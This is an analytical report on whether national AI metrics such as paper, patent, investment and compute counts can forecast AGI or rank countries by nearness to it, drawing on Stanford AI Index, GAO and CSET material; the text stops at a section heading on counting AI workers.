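# Whether National AI Metrics Can Be Linked to Reaching Artificial General Intelligence

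## What national AI metrics count and what a link to AGI would be

National AI metrics count or score a country's artificial intelligence (AI) activity, including its research papers, patents, investment in AI firms, hiring demand at those firms, and computing power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, although definitions differ in ways that matter. Governments and research institutes publish the metrics mainly to compare countries' strengths, but many readers also treat a rising count or a lead over a rival as a sign of who will build AGI and when.

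### Five families of count

The best-known compiler of national AI metrics is the AI Index, run by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Much of its data comes from other organisations, so a figure credited to Stanford may have originated elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists among its suppliers the networking site LinkedIn, the labour-market firm Lightcast, the data firm Quid and the research institute Epoch AI.

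The Index counts AI publications by running a program over OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, to pick out computer-science papers on AI topics. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the same report, the world total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, and China now publishes the most. The count covers only English-language work, and Stanford HAI warns that volume does not measure quality.

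Even within one chapter, the country that leads in patents depends on the measure. China leads in patents granted, South Korea leads in patents per head, and the United States has the higher-impact patents.

The gap between the United States and China is widest in funding. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of more than 23 to 1. Stanford HAI says private figures probably understate China's total investment because they leave out government guidance funds.

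Hiring counts are usually based on job adverts. According to the 2019 edition of the Index, AI-related posts rose from 0.26% of all US job adverts in 2010 to 1.32% in October 2019. Mind Matters' *Stanford’s AI Index Report*, an online article critical of the Index, highlighted these figures in 2020.

Computing power is the hardest of the five to attribute to a country. Stanford HAI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These estimates draw on company revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and cover only the world as a whole. The count available for individual countries is the number of data centres, which is 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China. It is a cruder measure because it counts a small server hall the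 same as a vast training site.

### Drivers and signals

Anyone comparing countries has far too many national AI metrics to choose from. In May 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to choosing among them, at the request of four senators. GAO drew on survey responses from 57 experts and meetings with 24. It also reviewed seven existing frameworks, including those of the International Monetary Fund, the consultancy Oxford Insights and the news company Tortoise Media. Their indicators range from AI papers to the reliability of the postal service, and some compilers combine their indicators into a composite index, a single score per country.

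GAO sorts indicators into *drivers*, which describe actions or conditions that cause or enable an outcome, and *signals*, which describe progress toward an outcome. Its standard example of a driver is investment in research and development, since the money enables advances in AI models. Signals include papers, patents and job vacancies, which GAO reads as a sign of demand for workers and of gaps in their skills.

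GAO's categories overlap. It counts AI researchers as both a driver of research and a signal of a country's workforce. It classes supercomputers and data centres as signals, even though AI developers use up computing power much as they use up money. Forecasters call computing power an *input*, a resource that goes into research, and a paper or patent a *research output*, a countable product of research. GAO labels an indicator by its role in a particular assessment, so the same number can change label when the question changes.

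Still, the distinction is useful because drivers and signals support different inferences. A forecaster can reason forward from a driver such as funding, which pays for the staff and chips that yield better systems. That requires knowing how much improvement each extra dollar buys, and the forecast can fail if the money buys little. A forecaster can also reason backward from a signal such as the number of papers, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. That requires knowing how often the signal appears without progress toward AGI, and the forecast can fail if the number of papers grew for other reasons.

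Both definitions also contain the word "outcome", and GAO makes choosing an outcome the first step of any assessment. It offers twelve examples in three groups (economic growth and innovation, societal well-being, strategic influence and national security), ranging from higher productivity and high-wage jobs to influence over global AI standards. AGI is not among them, but the list is illustrative and analysts may choose their own outcomes, so the omission doesn't imply a judgement about AGI. GAO calls patents a signal of progress, but not specifically of progress toward AGI, so anyone claiming that link has to argue for it separately. GAO also says that its framework assesses broad trends in the field, not changes in particular organisations' software or hardware, and the arrival of AGI would be a change in one organisation's software.

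### What would count as arrival

Suppose an analyst does choose AGI as the outcome. Which AGI?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a 2023 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind instead proposed six levels: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". A system reaches "Emerging AGI" when it does as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the DeepMind researchers already place OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini at that level.

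Forecasts of AGI concern different events under the two definitions. At the lowest level of DeepMind's scale, AGI already exists, so the date of its arrival is a historical question. Under OpenAI's definition, a forecaster has to predict when machines will outperform people at most economically valuable work. If that includes cooking, nursing and plumbing, progress in robotics matters a great deal, whereas DeepMind's definition excludes physical tasks. The same paper count might be decent evidence about one of these events and worthless as evidence about the other.

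Neither definition is quite complete. The DeepMind paper leaves open which tasks to test and how many a system must pass to count as general. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time". If he is right, there may be no date to predict. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) do not define AGI in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the term gives an illusion of consensus about what researchers are trying to build.

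This report's working definition of AGI is a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. This is stricter than DeepMind's lowest level of AGI, but probably easier to meet than the definition in OpenAI's charter because it leaves out physical work.

### Three questions in one

"Who is winning the race to AGI?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Forecasting when AGI will arrive anywhere in the world requires world totals and the rate at which resources turn into better systems. A useful paper from Beijing would bring that date forward as much as an equally useful one from Boston. A shift in shares between countries matters to the forecast only if it changes the world total or the quality of the work.

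Asking which country will reach AGI first requires comparing countries but not predicting a date. Different metrics put different countries ahead. China leads in papers, citations and patent grants. The United States leads in private investment, data centres and what Epoch AI calls notable models, with 50 releases in 2025 against China's 30. The counts can't establish which of these leads matters for AGI, so someone has to judge. The counts also depend on conventions for assigning work to countries. Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based, so a joint project between two countries counts once for each. A data centre in the United States counts as American even though TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip.

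Judging how close a country is to AGI requires a defined endpoint and a scale of distance from it, and so a measure of what AI systems can do (a capability measure). Resources are a poor substitute. Stanford HAI found that the best US model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026. If private investment measured closeness to AGI, the 23-to-1 ratio of US to Chinese investment should have produced a much wider gap, even allowing for the Chinese state money it leaves out.

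Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a country could lead all its rivals and still be forty years from AGI, or AGI could be two years away even though nobody can predict where it will appear.

### Validity, criterion and likelihood ratio

*Validity* is the degree to which a measure supports the conclusion drawn from it. A count of AI papers can be a valid measure of how much AI research a country publishes but not of how soon it will have AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the related term *external validity* for whether a measurement corresponds to the real-world thing it is meant to capture, and they argue that vague goals undermine it.

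In a hypothetical example from GAO, analysts want to rank countries by their influence over AI standards and consider using membership in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They then learn that ISO has three classes of member and that only full members vote on standards. Because membership is a bad measure of influence, they switch to the level of participation. They could find the fault because influence on standards works through a voting procedure that anyone can look up.

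A measure's *criterion* is the outcome it is meant to predict and is checked against. An employer who tests job applicants, for example, can check a year later whether the high scorers do better work. When national metrics are used to predict AGI, the criterion is the arrival of AGI, of which there is no agreed case. GAO advises analysts to check proxy indicators where they can, for instance with correlation analysis, but analysts cannot correlate national metrics with an outcome for which they have no data.

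Without a criterion one can still ask how much a count ought to move a reasonable person's belief. The tool for this is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule then says how to update:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

As a hypothetical example, someone assigns a 30% probability to AGI arriving within five years, and the number of AI papers worldwide then doubles. If the probability of such a doubling is 0.90 when AGI is that close and 0.85 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.30 / 0.70, about 0.429, by this ratio gives odds of about 0.454. That is a probability of 31.2%, so the doubling raises the estimate by about one percentage point.

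The belief barely moves because the doubling was nearly as likely either way. The number of AI papers can double because the field becomes fashionable, because more students are trained, or because older topics are relabeled as AI, and all of this can happen even if AGI is decades away. If the second probability had been 0.30 instead of 0.85, the same doubling would have raised the belief from 30% to 56%.

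Many weak signs could, in principle, add up. It would take fifteen independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.06, to raise the belief from 30% to above 50%. But national metrics are hardly independent. GAO warns that paper counts and research spending may measure overlapping aspects of research capacity. A boom in AI also raises funding, hiring, papers and patents together, so five rising metrics may provide little more evidence than one.

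With the same invented numbers, if papers had failed to double, the probabilities of that result would have been 0.10 and 0.15, and the belief would have dropped from 30% to 22%. A stall in something that AGI probably requires can be more informative than its growth, which is a reason to watch the counts.

### The sceptical argument and the reply

In a Mind Matters article about the 2019 edition of the AI Index, Jeffrey Funk, who writes about technology bubbles, and the economist Gary Smith argued that the Index reported trends in AI-related data without tracking AI's progress. They compared its figures to the "eyeballs" and "hits" that investors counted during the dot-com bubble of 1995–2000. They wanted evidence of AI's effect on productivity.

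Some of the piece's claims have not held up. Its complaint was too sweeping even then, since one of the eight highlights it listed was technical. The time to train a large image classifier had fallen from about three hours to 88 seconds in under two years. The piece also claimed that AI had used up its easy successes and had done very little measurable for the economy. By 2026 Stanford HAI could cite studies showing productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development. But these results do not justify the inference the piece attacked. The counts rose and capable systems followed, but one such case cannot show how often counts rise without capable systems following.

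Funk and Smith were writing about AI's progress and economic value, and AGI dates did not come into it. Extended to AGI, the sceptical argument goes like this:

1. Funk and Smith: counts of papers and conference attendance report activity around AI and do not track its progress.
2. Funk and Smith, from the dot-com case: in a boom, such activity can climb whether or not the technology delivers.
3. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues: researchers disagree about what AGI is, and vagueness of this kind undermines attempts to measure it.
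4. Conclusion, which none of these authors draws about national metrics: the counts support no date for AGI and no ranking of countries by nearness to it.

The reply is a reconstruction of what a defender of the counts would need to say. GAO supplies two of the premises, in each case about competitiveness and not about AGI:

1. Common ground with most sceptics: nobody can observe the arrival of AGI before it happens.
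2. GAO: where direct measurement is limited or unavailable, analysts can turn to a proxy.
3. GAO: research investment and the number of researchers drive AI research.
4. The defender's conclusion: inputs are all that anyone can measure before AGI exists, so forecasts should rest on them.

The sceptics go too far when they conclude that the counts carry no information. That would require a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and the fact that activity can climb without progress shows only that the ratio is modest. The ratio may also differ between kinds of count. Developers use computing power, not patents, to train models, so a criticism that applies to patent counts may not apply to chip counts.

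Even if national AI metrics were the only evidence available, that would not make them good enough to yield a date for AGI. GAO allows the use of proxies but warns that they "capture related but not identical concepts" and advises checking them, which can't be done without a criterion for AGI. It is also doubtful that these metrics are the only evidence, because measures of AI capability already exist. For example, Stanford HAI reports that the success rate of AI agents on OSWorld, a test of real computer tasks, rose from 12% to about 66%.

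## Publication and patent counts

A country's total of AI papers depends on which database the compilers search, which papers they classify as AI, how they assign papers to countries, and whether they take citations into account. Patent totals depend on similar choices. Several of these choices are reasonable, yet they can change which country ranks first.

### From a paper to a national total

For the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI identifies AI publications in OpenAlex with the CSO Classifier, a program that compares each title and abstract with a map of 15,000 computer-science topics. The program looks for exact topic names, then uses the meanings of words to infer related topics, and finally drops outliers and adds the broader fields to which the remaining topics belong. This method is broad, and it classifies 40.9% of all computer-science publications in OpenAlex as AI.

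Stanford HAI assigns papers to countries by the authors' institutions, as it does models. A paper by a Chinese student at Stanford therefore adds to the US total, whatever the student's nationality. Stanford HAI uses *whole counting*, in which a paper by two authors in the United States and one in China counts once for each country. *Fractional counting* would give two-thirds of the paper to the United States and one-third to China. Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often collaborate abroad.

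The share of AI papers with no known country jumped to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the metadata. China's share of all AI papers that year was 17.8% and the US share was 7.3%, but among papers with a known country, the shares were about 29% and 12%. China probably leads, since the United States would overtake it only if the US share of the unattributed papers exceeded China's by 27 percentage points. The trend is less certain because the US share fell by three points in the same year that the unknown share jumped, and some of that fall may be due to missing addresses.

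Weighting papers by citations is meant to correct for volume. China also leads on this measure, with 20.6% of AI citations in 2024 against 19.5% for Europe and 12.6% for the United States, but it leads the United States because it publishes many more papers. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives roughly 1.2 for China and 1.7 for the United States, so the average US paper receives about 1.4 times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

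A country's rank can also depend on the type of publication counted. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) found that China led in journal papers and, for the first time in 2020, in citations to them. The United States led in conference papers and in citations to them, so an analyst could have ranked either country first in the same year. Conference papers fell from 36.6% of AI publications in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, so a total across all venues now gives less weight to those where the United States was strongest.

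### From a patent to a national total

A patent application shows only that someone wants protection, whereas a grant means that an examiner accepted the claim, often years later. An inventor who seeks protection in five countries may end up with five patents but only one *patent family*, the set of filings for a single invention. Whoever compiles the counts also has to decide which country to credit. If an engineer in Toronto invents something for a Californian company, which then patents it in China, the patent could be counted for Canada as the inventor's country, the United States as the applicant's, or China as the patent office's.

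Stanford HAI counts granted patents, using a European Patent Office database, and groups them into patent families when it analyses citations. One of its patent charts lists the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization alongside countries, which suggests the chart sorts patents by patent office. If the national totals follow the same rule, China's total includes foreign firms' patents in China and excludes Chinese firms' patents abroad. Stanford HAI urges caution with all these comparisons because patent law and standards differ between countries.

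The number of AI patents granted worldwide rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024. China accounted for 74.2% of the 2024 grants, up from under 20% a decade earlier, while the US share fell from a peak of 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1%. South Korea had the highest rate, at 14.3 grants per 100,000 people, about twice China's rate and three times the US rate.

Analysts often use forward citations, which are citations from later patents, as a rough measure of a patent's influence. US patents receive 51.9% of the forward citations to AI patents, which Stanford HAI contrasts with the 12.1% US share of AI patent volume. This comparison is somewhat unfair to China because the citations are to patents granted between 2010 and 2024. The US share of grants was far higher earlier in that period, and older patents have had longer to collect citations. Applicants in every country also tend to cite domestic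 patents.

### China and the United States on six measures

The table shows Stanford HAI's figures for these counts alongside its count of notable AI models. The last column is China's figure divided by the US figure.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 6.1 |
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
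| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Forward citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | 0.6 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |

China leads by a wide margin on measures of volume, but its lead shrinks or disappears on more selective measures. However, China's count among the 100 most-cited papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the US count fell from 64 to 46.

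Publication counts can be a poor guide to where notable models are built. Europe published 11.1% of AI papers in 2024, more than the United States, and received more citations, yet it released two notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States. Much of this difference arises because most papers come from academia and most notable models come from industry. Universities and other academic institutions produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and industry produced 11.5%. In 2025, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models and academia produced one.

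The model count also has weaknesses. Epoch AI selects the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. Stanford HAI's report gives 50 US models and 30 Chinese ones, but the report's web page gives 59 and 35. The ratio is about the same, so the US lead looks more reliable than the exact numbers. The count also does not measure what the models can do. The number of notable models fell in 2025 even though the best systems kept improving.

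### Douglas and Verstyuk's 5:1 relation

Comparing countries in a single year doesn't show whether research output and AI performance grow together over decades. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) tried to answer that question in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, using time series that go as far back as the 1970s. They found that the numbers of AI papers and patents double about every ten years, while computing resources double about every two.

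To follow performance as well, they built a capability measure, the Aggregate State of the Art in Machine Learning (ASOTA) Index. Its raw material is Papers With Code, a public database of test results. The index uses 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset, for example translation from English to German on one particular collection of sentences. They calculated it day by day:

1. For each pairing with a new record, work out the improvement as a proportion of the old record.
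2. Average the improvements, giving more weight to pairings for which researchers have submitted more results.
3. Multiply the average by the number of pairings that improved, and divide by the number that entered the database in the past year.
4. Raise the index by the resulting percentage.

They then took the logarithm of the series and set it to 1 in 2009, when the database first covered 50 pairings.

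Suppose two records fall on the same day. Accuracy on a popular test with 30 results rises from 80% to 84%, a relative gain of 5%, and accuracy on an obscure test with 10 results rises from 50% to 60%, a relative gain of 20%. The average gain, weighted by number of results, is 8.75%. If 100 pairings joined the database in the past year, the index rises by 8.75% × 2/100, or 0.175%.

An index of this kind can keep growing after AI systems reach the maximum score on individual tests, because researchers keep adding harder ones. But it gives more weight to tests that attract more submissions, so it partly measures attention, which is what sceptics say paper counts measure. It also has no level that corresponds to AGI.

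To explain the gap between the two growth rates, Douglas and Verstyuk borrowed a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is research output, K the stock of computing power, L the number of researchers, and A everything else that affects productivity. The exponents come from payroll data. If markets are competitive, each exponent equals the share of an industry's income that goes to that input, and in US research and development services about 80% goes to staff. That leaves 20% for capital, which in this model means computers.

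With an exponent of 0.2, output doubles once for every five doublings of computing power, because five doublings are a 32-fold increase and 32 to the power of 0.2 is 2. If computing power doubles every two years, output doubles every ten.

This arithmetic covers only the contribution of computers. If the number of researchers also doubled over the decade, the formula would multiply output by a further 1.74, and papers would grow about 3.5-fold. An exact 5:1 ratio therefore requires staff numbers and productivity to have no net effect. That requirement fits poorly with Douglas and Verstyuk's own argument that the contribution of researchers is underappreciated, though they regard the growth of computing power as the main driver of progress.

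Douglas and Verstyuk's model accounts for 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents, and between 66% and 79% in the measures of AI performance. They fixed the exponent in advance from payroll data instead of tuning it to fit, which counts in the model's favour. However, series that all grow steadily for decades are easy to fit to one another, and Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that their sample is small.

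Although the overall doubling time is ten years, they report that patents have grown much faster since 2012, at about the same rate as the benchmarks, which double every 2.5 to 3 years. Patent grants in the AI Index similarly doubled about every 2.7 years between 2010 and 2024, while its paper counts doubled about every eight years between 2013 and 2024.

Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that their figure for computing as a whole understates the resources going into AI, because AI's share of all computing power has grown. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They also cite an estimate that the computing power used to train milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. Five doublings at that pace take 2.5 years, which is close to the actual rate for benchmarks and recent patents but, as they point out, not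 for papers.

Papers, patents and test scores have all risen over the long run, which counts against the view that research output has nothing to do with progress toward AGI. But this evidence gives little support to using paper counts to gauge that progress, because at these growth rates the benchmark index rises 10-fold to 16-fold in the time that papers take to double.

The study also does not compare countries. Its inputs are American (investment in computers, numbers of computer scientists and systems analysts, and pay), and it does not test whether a country with more papers makes more progress. Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the "AI winters", the slumps in funding and ideas of 1974–80 and 1987–2000, do not stand out as exceptions to their model. This gives the model limited support, because their data before 2000 have only one point per decade. A count that kept rising through a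 slump would be of little use as a sign that AGI was near.

### Tracking China's work on general AI

A more targeted approach is to look only for papers about general systems, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has tried to do for China. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) set out to identify who in China was working toward "general AI", which they defined as software that can function autonomously in unfamiliar situations. They avoided the term AGI because they did not want to use human intelligence as the standard. Some of the work they tracked would therefore fall short of the definition of AGI used here.

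They described about 30 institutions in three areas: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces. They chose the institutions for their professional standing, accomplishments and published research, and for declarations of intent on Chinese websites that they considered reliable. To find papers, they compiled lists of warning signs and a bilingual list of keywords, then used them to search a merged collection of scholarly databases, their own records and the internet. The collection included the main Chinese-language database, so it covered work that the AI Index leaves out.

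An earlier worldwide survey had dropped Xiamen University from its list of AGI programmes. In 2021, Hannas and colleagues found a new AI institute there, professors who spoke of AGI as a goal, and 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent. They presented the case as a success for the system, though they conceded that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme.

The researchers acknowledged that they had failed to notice Wuhan until they ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers in Chinese journals. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second in 2020, with 1,249 papers. Before the ranking, they had also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in the city and dismissed a $10.2 million brain-mapping grant as an outlier.

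The Wuhan case supports the use of raw counts, because a simple ranking drew attention to a place that specialists had missed. But the same school had already ranked first in 2015, and announcements about the computing centre and a planned general-AI platform, rather than the ranking, connected Wuhan with general AI. The paper count prompted a closer look but didn't show what the researchers there were building.

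A follow-up, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, examined the papers themselves. The team searched for work from 2018 to 2022 on a dozen problems that they regarded as obstacles to AGI, including reasoning, memory and learning from few examples. The first search found about 500 papers, and the team removed those outside its scope. They then used an expert's judgement, the journal's standing, the source of funding, citations and downloads to choose which of the rest were interesting enough to base further searches on. Searching for other work by the same researchers added about 130 papers, for a total of 506. After more searches and pruning, the final collection held 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors, with the largest concentration in Beijing. CSET concluded that China's stated aim of building AGI was genuine.

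The papers support that conclusion about intent reasonably well, but they cannot show how far China has got. The team did not apply the same search to the United States or any other country, so it is unclear whether 850 is a lot. The selection also rested on expert opinion, so another group could not reproduce it. Hannas and colleagues had already written in 2022 that advanced AI had "no metrics to measure progress", and they did not claim to supply one.

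The twelve most prolific institutions in the 2023 study were all universities or research institutes, led by Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. None was a company, whereas the e-commerce company Alibaba alone released 11 notable models in 2025. The study did not focus on large language models, however, and the 2022 list of institutions did include Alibaba and Baidu. But that list drew on public statements as well as papers. Alibaba's research arm had announced in June 2021 that it aimed to build the world's leading AGI model, so on this point its public statement was a better guide than publication records.

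### What inflates the counts

Most AI papers and patents have little to do with general systems. CSET's team set aside thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, facial recognition and similar applications. In the AI Index, about 34,000 of the 258,000 papers from 2024 are labelled "generative AI", the topic closest to what the leading laboratories sell. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in wind power and other energy technology. One patent that Stanford HAI cites as an example uses machine learning to divide computing resources among services in a data centre.

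Restricting the counts to highly cited work improves them. The United States is narrowly ahead of China in the top 100 papers, which is closer to the ranking by notable models than the raw totals are. But researchers cite papers they find useful, and a widely used dataset or medical application may be useful without bringing AGI any closer. Citations also take years to accumulate, so the filter works less well on new papers, which are the ones forecasters most need to judge.

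Incentives also inflate the counts. A university that promotes staff by how many papers they publish gives them a reason to split one result into three articles, and a city that pays firms for each patent gives them a reason to patent trivial inventions. Totals then rise without any change in the technology. The Chinese patent figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. About 44% of China's AI patents have received no citations ten years after publication, compared with 19% of US ones, though Stanford HAI notes that different citation habits may account for part of the gap. CSET also describes poor or fake scholarship as a problem that plagued China for decades.

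The best answer to this objection is to compare each country with its own past. If promotion rules inflate every year's total by half, the growth rate is unaffected. The comparison fails if the rules change or if a government introduces or withdraws a subsidy, as it may well do when it adopts a new national AI plan.

A company may also patent minor variations on an idea to block its rivals, or to have something to bargain with if one of them sues. It may not patent its best training method, because a patent would tell competitors how the method works. Counting only patent families that cover several countries would exclude many of the weaker patents, since firms pay separately for protection in each country, but it would still miss inventions kept as trade secrets.

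### What the leading laboratories keep back

The laboratories most likely to build AGI have become less willing to publish how their systems work. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without it. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models and released it as open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) reported a study that found the industry was withholding key information.

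The same has happened to research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. In an article on researchers leaving DeepMind, Fortune (2026) cited analysts who thought the stricter rules might have made the laboratory less attractive to researchers. The number of industry papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while industry's share of notable models grew. The drop is probably smaller than it looks. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities.

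Companies still publish research, though. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,178 safety and reliability papers, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It finds that the companies' work concentrated increasingly on aligning models with their developers' intentions and on testing them before release. If companies publish this kind of work freely while withholding their training methods, their paper counts may remain high even as the papers reveal less about progress toward AGI.

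A six-month embargo only delays papers, so it hardly affects an annual total of more than a quarter of a million. But a forecaster cares about the few papers that describe a real advance, and those are the most likely to be late or missing. Secrecy could even mean that fewer papers accompany faster progress, because a laboratory that makes a breakthrough has a strong reason to stop publishing, as physicists did with their work on nuclear fission around the start of the Second World War.

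Analysts can try to use a lack of publications as evidence, but laboratories withhold research for several reasons. Hannas and colleagues included the "disappearance" of important researchers or lines of research among their warning signs. According to Fortune, however, DeepMind's new rules made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products, so a gap in its publications could conceal a disappointing result as easily as a breakthrough.

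## Funding and hiring counts

A laboratory can keep its training methods secret, but it still has to raise money and recruit staff, and both leave public traces. Investment and hiring figures may therefore capture activity that publication counts miss because of secrecy, though they have measurement problems of their own.

### How compilers count investment

Stanford HAI takes its investment figures from Quid, which adds up private funding rounds, mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public share offerings. The world total for 2025 was $581.7 billion, more than double the year before. When Stanford HAI compares countries, it counts only private rounds, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. These rounds came to $344.7 billion.

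Private funding rounds raise money from outside investors, so counting them misses what large companies spend on AI from their own revenue. This gap is serious because Google and Alibaba, which don't depend on venture capital, released more notable models in 2025 than any company except OpenAI. The table gives Stanford HAI's figures for six countries in 2025.

| Country | Private AI investment ($bn) | Newly funded AI companies | Notable AI models |
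|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 1,953 | 50 |
| China | 12.4 | 161 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 172 | 1 |
| France | 4.4 | 84 | 1 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 79 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 59 | 5 |

Britain attracted more than three times as much private investment as South Korea but released only one notable model, while South Korea released five. LG AI Research, which belongs to a conglomerate that can fund research from its own budget, released four models that year. The number of newly funded companies is no better a guide, since Britain ranks ahead of China. Chatham House, a British policy institute, criticised this kind of count in 2023 because it counts a small venture the same as a large, prolific research organisation.

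Analysts can find some of the missing spending in company accounts. Stanford HAI charts the capital expenditure of Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, meaning their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Capital expenditure leaves out most salaries and includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. It can also be unclear which country to credit. Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, which an analyst could count for the United States, where the company is based, or for India.

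Public budgets look small beside these sums. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in US public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, roughly 7% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone. Its European figure, $3.7 billion over the same period, covers only contracts, so the two are not strictly comparable. Such a count would also miss classified programmes, tax breaks, and general university funding that pays for AI research. Chatham House adds that a national total cannot reflect differences in how governments spend the money.

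### Counting the same money twice

Combining these sources to get a complete figure also counts some money more than once. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI laboratory. The laboratory pays $6 billion of it to rent computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company spends $5 billion of that on chips. Adding the funding round, the laboratory's computing bill and the cloud company's capital expenditure gives $21 billion, although only $10 billion entered the industry.

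Stanford HAI reports all three kinds of figure separately in the same chapter. OpenAI's computing bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, and Stanford HAI notes that such bills are largely for rented cloud capacity. Adding these bills to the cloud companies' spending would count many of the same chips twice.

Quid's total for corporate investment can also include the same money twice, because it covers $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions. If an AI company raises $10 billion and uses $6 billion of that to buy another AI company, both deals enter the total. The $6 billion goes to the acquired company's previous owners, who may spend none of it on AI.

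Funding announcements are even less reliable. OpenAI and its partners in Stargate, a data-centre venture, said in January 2025 that they would invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. Anyone who adds that to a national total has to pick a figure from a fivefold range and count money that nobody has yet spent.

### The size of the American lead

The best-known comparison is the 23-to-1 ratio of US to Chinese private investment in 2025, which was an unusual year. US private investment grew by 160% and China's by 32%, which implies a ratio of about 12 to 1 in 2024. From 2013 to 2025, the totals were $757.3 billion and $131.8 billion, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. A few deals also strongly affect the annual figure. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025, more than three times China's private total for the year.

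Quid's figures also leave out China's government guidance funds, which are state-initiated investment funds meant to earn a return and advance government priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That sum covers 24 years, so it can't be added directly to one year's private investment. Spread evenly, it comes to about $7.7 billion a year, and adding this to China's private total for 2025 would reduce the ratio from 23:1 to about 14:1.

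Spreading the total evenly over the years probably understates recent spending, since there were few AI companies to fund in 2000. But for China to match US private investment in 2025, the guidance funds would have needed to provide $273 billion in one year, about one and a half times their estimated total for all 24 years. The American lead in outside investment is therefore very likely real, though its size is uncertain. Quid's figures cannot be used to tell whether the United States also leads in spending from companies' own revenue, or by how much.

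### What the capability gap shows about money

CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that the best US model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a benchmark that rates models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. These ratings have an arbitrary zero point, so the percentage means little by itself. If the top rating is about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and under the usual formula voters would prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time.

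Models clearly do not improve in proportion to a year's private investment, but money could still matter a great deal. If each tenfold increase in spending produced the same fixed improvement, spending 23 times as much would produce only about 1.4 of those improvements. Also, much of the money investors committed in 2025 had bought little by March 2026, and the models on Arena depended largely on earlier spending, when the ratio was lower. Some of the money does not go toward making models more capable. About half of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025 went to running its models for users, and investors put more than $10 billion into AI companies in pharmaceuticals.

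Chinese developers can learn from what American ones have already tried, so catching up may cost much less than leading. If so, American spending could determine how fast AI advances worldwide even while the gap between the two countries stays narrow. The small gap is good evidence against using investment to predict which country will reach AGI first, but much weaker evidence about whether investment affects when AGI arrives.

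### How compilers count AI workers

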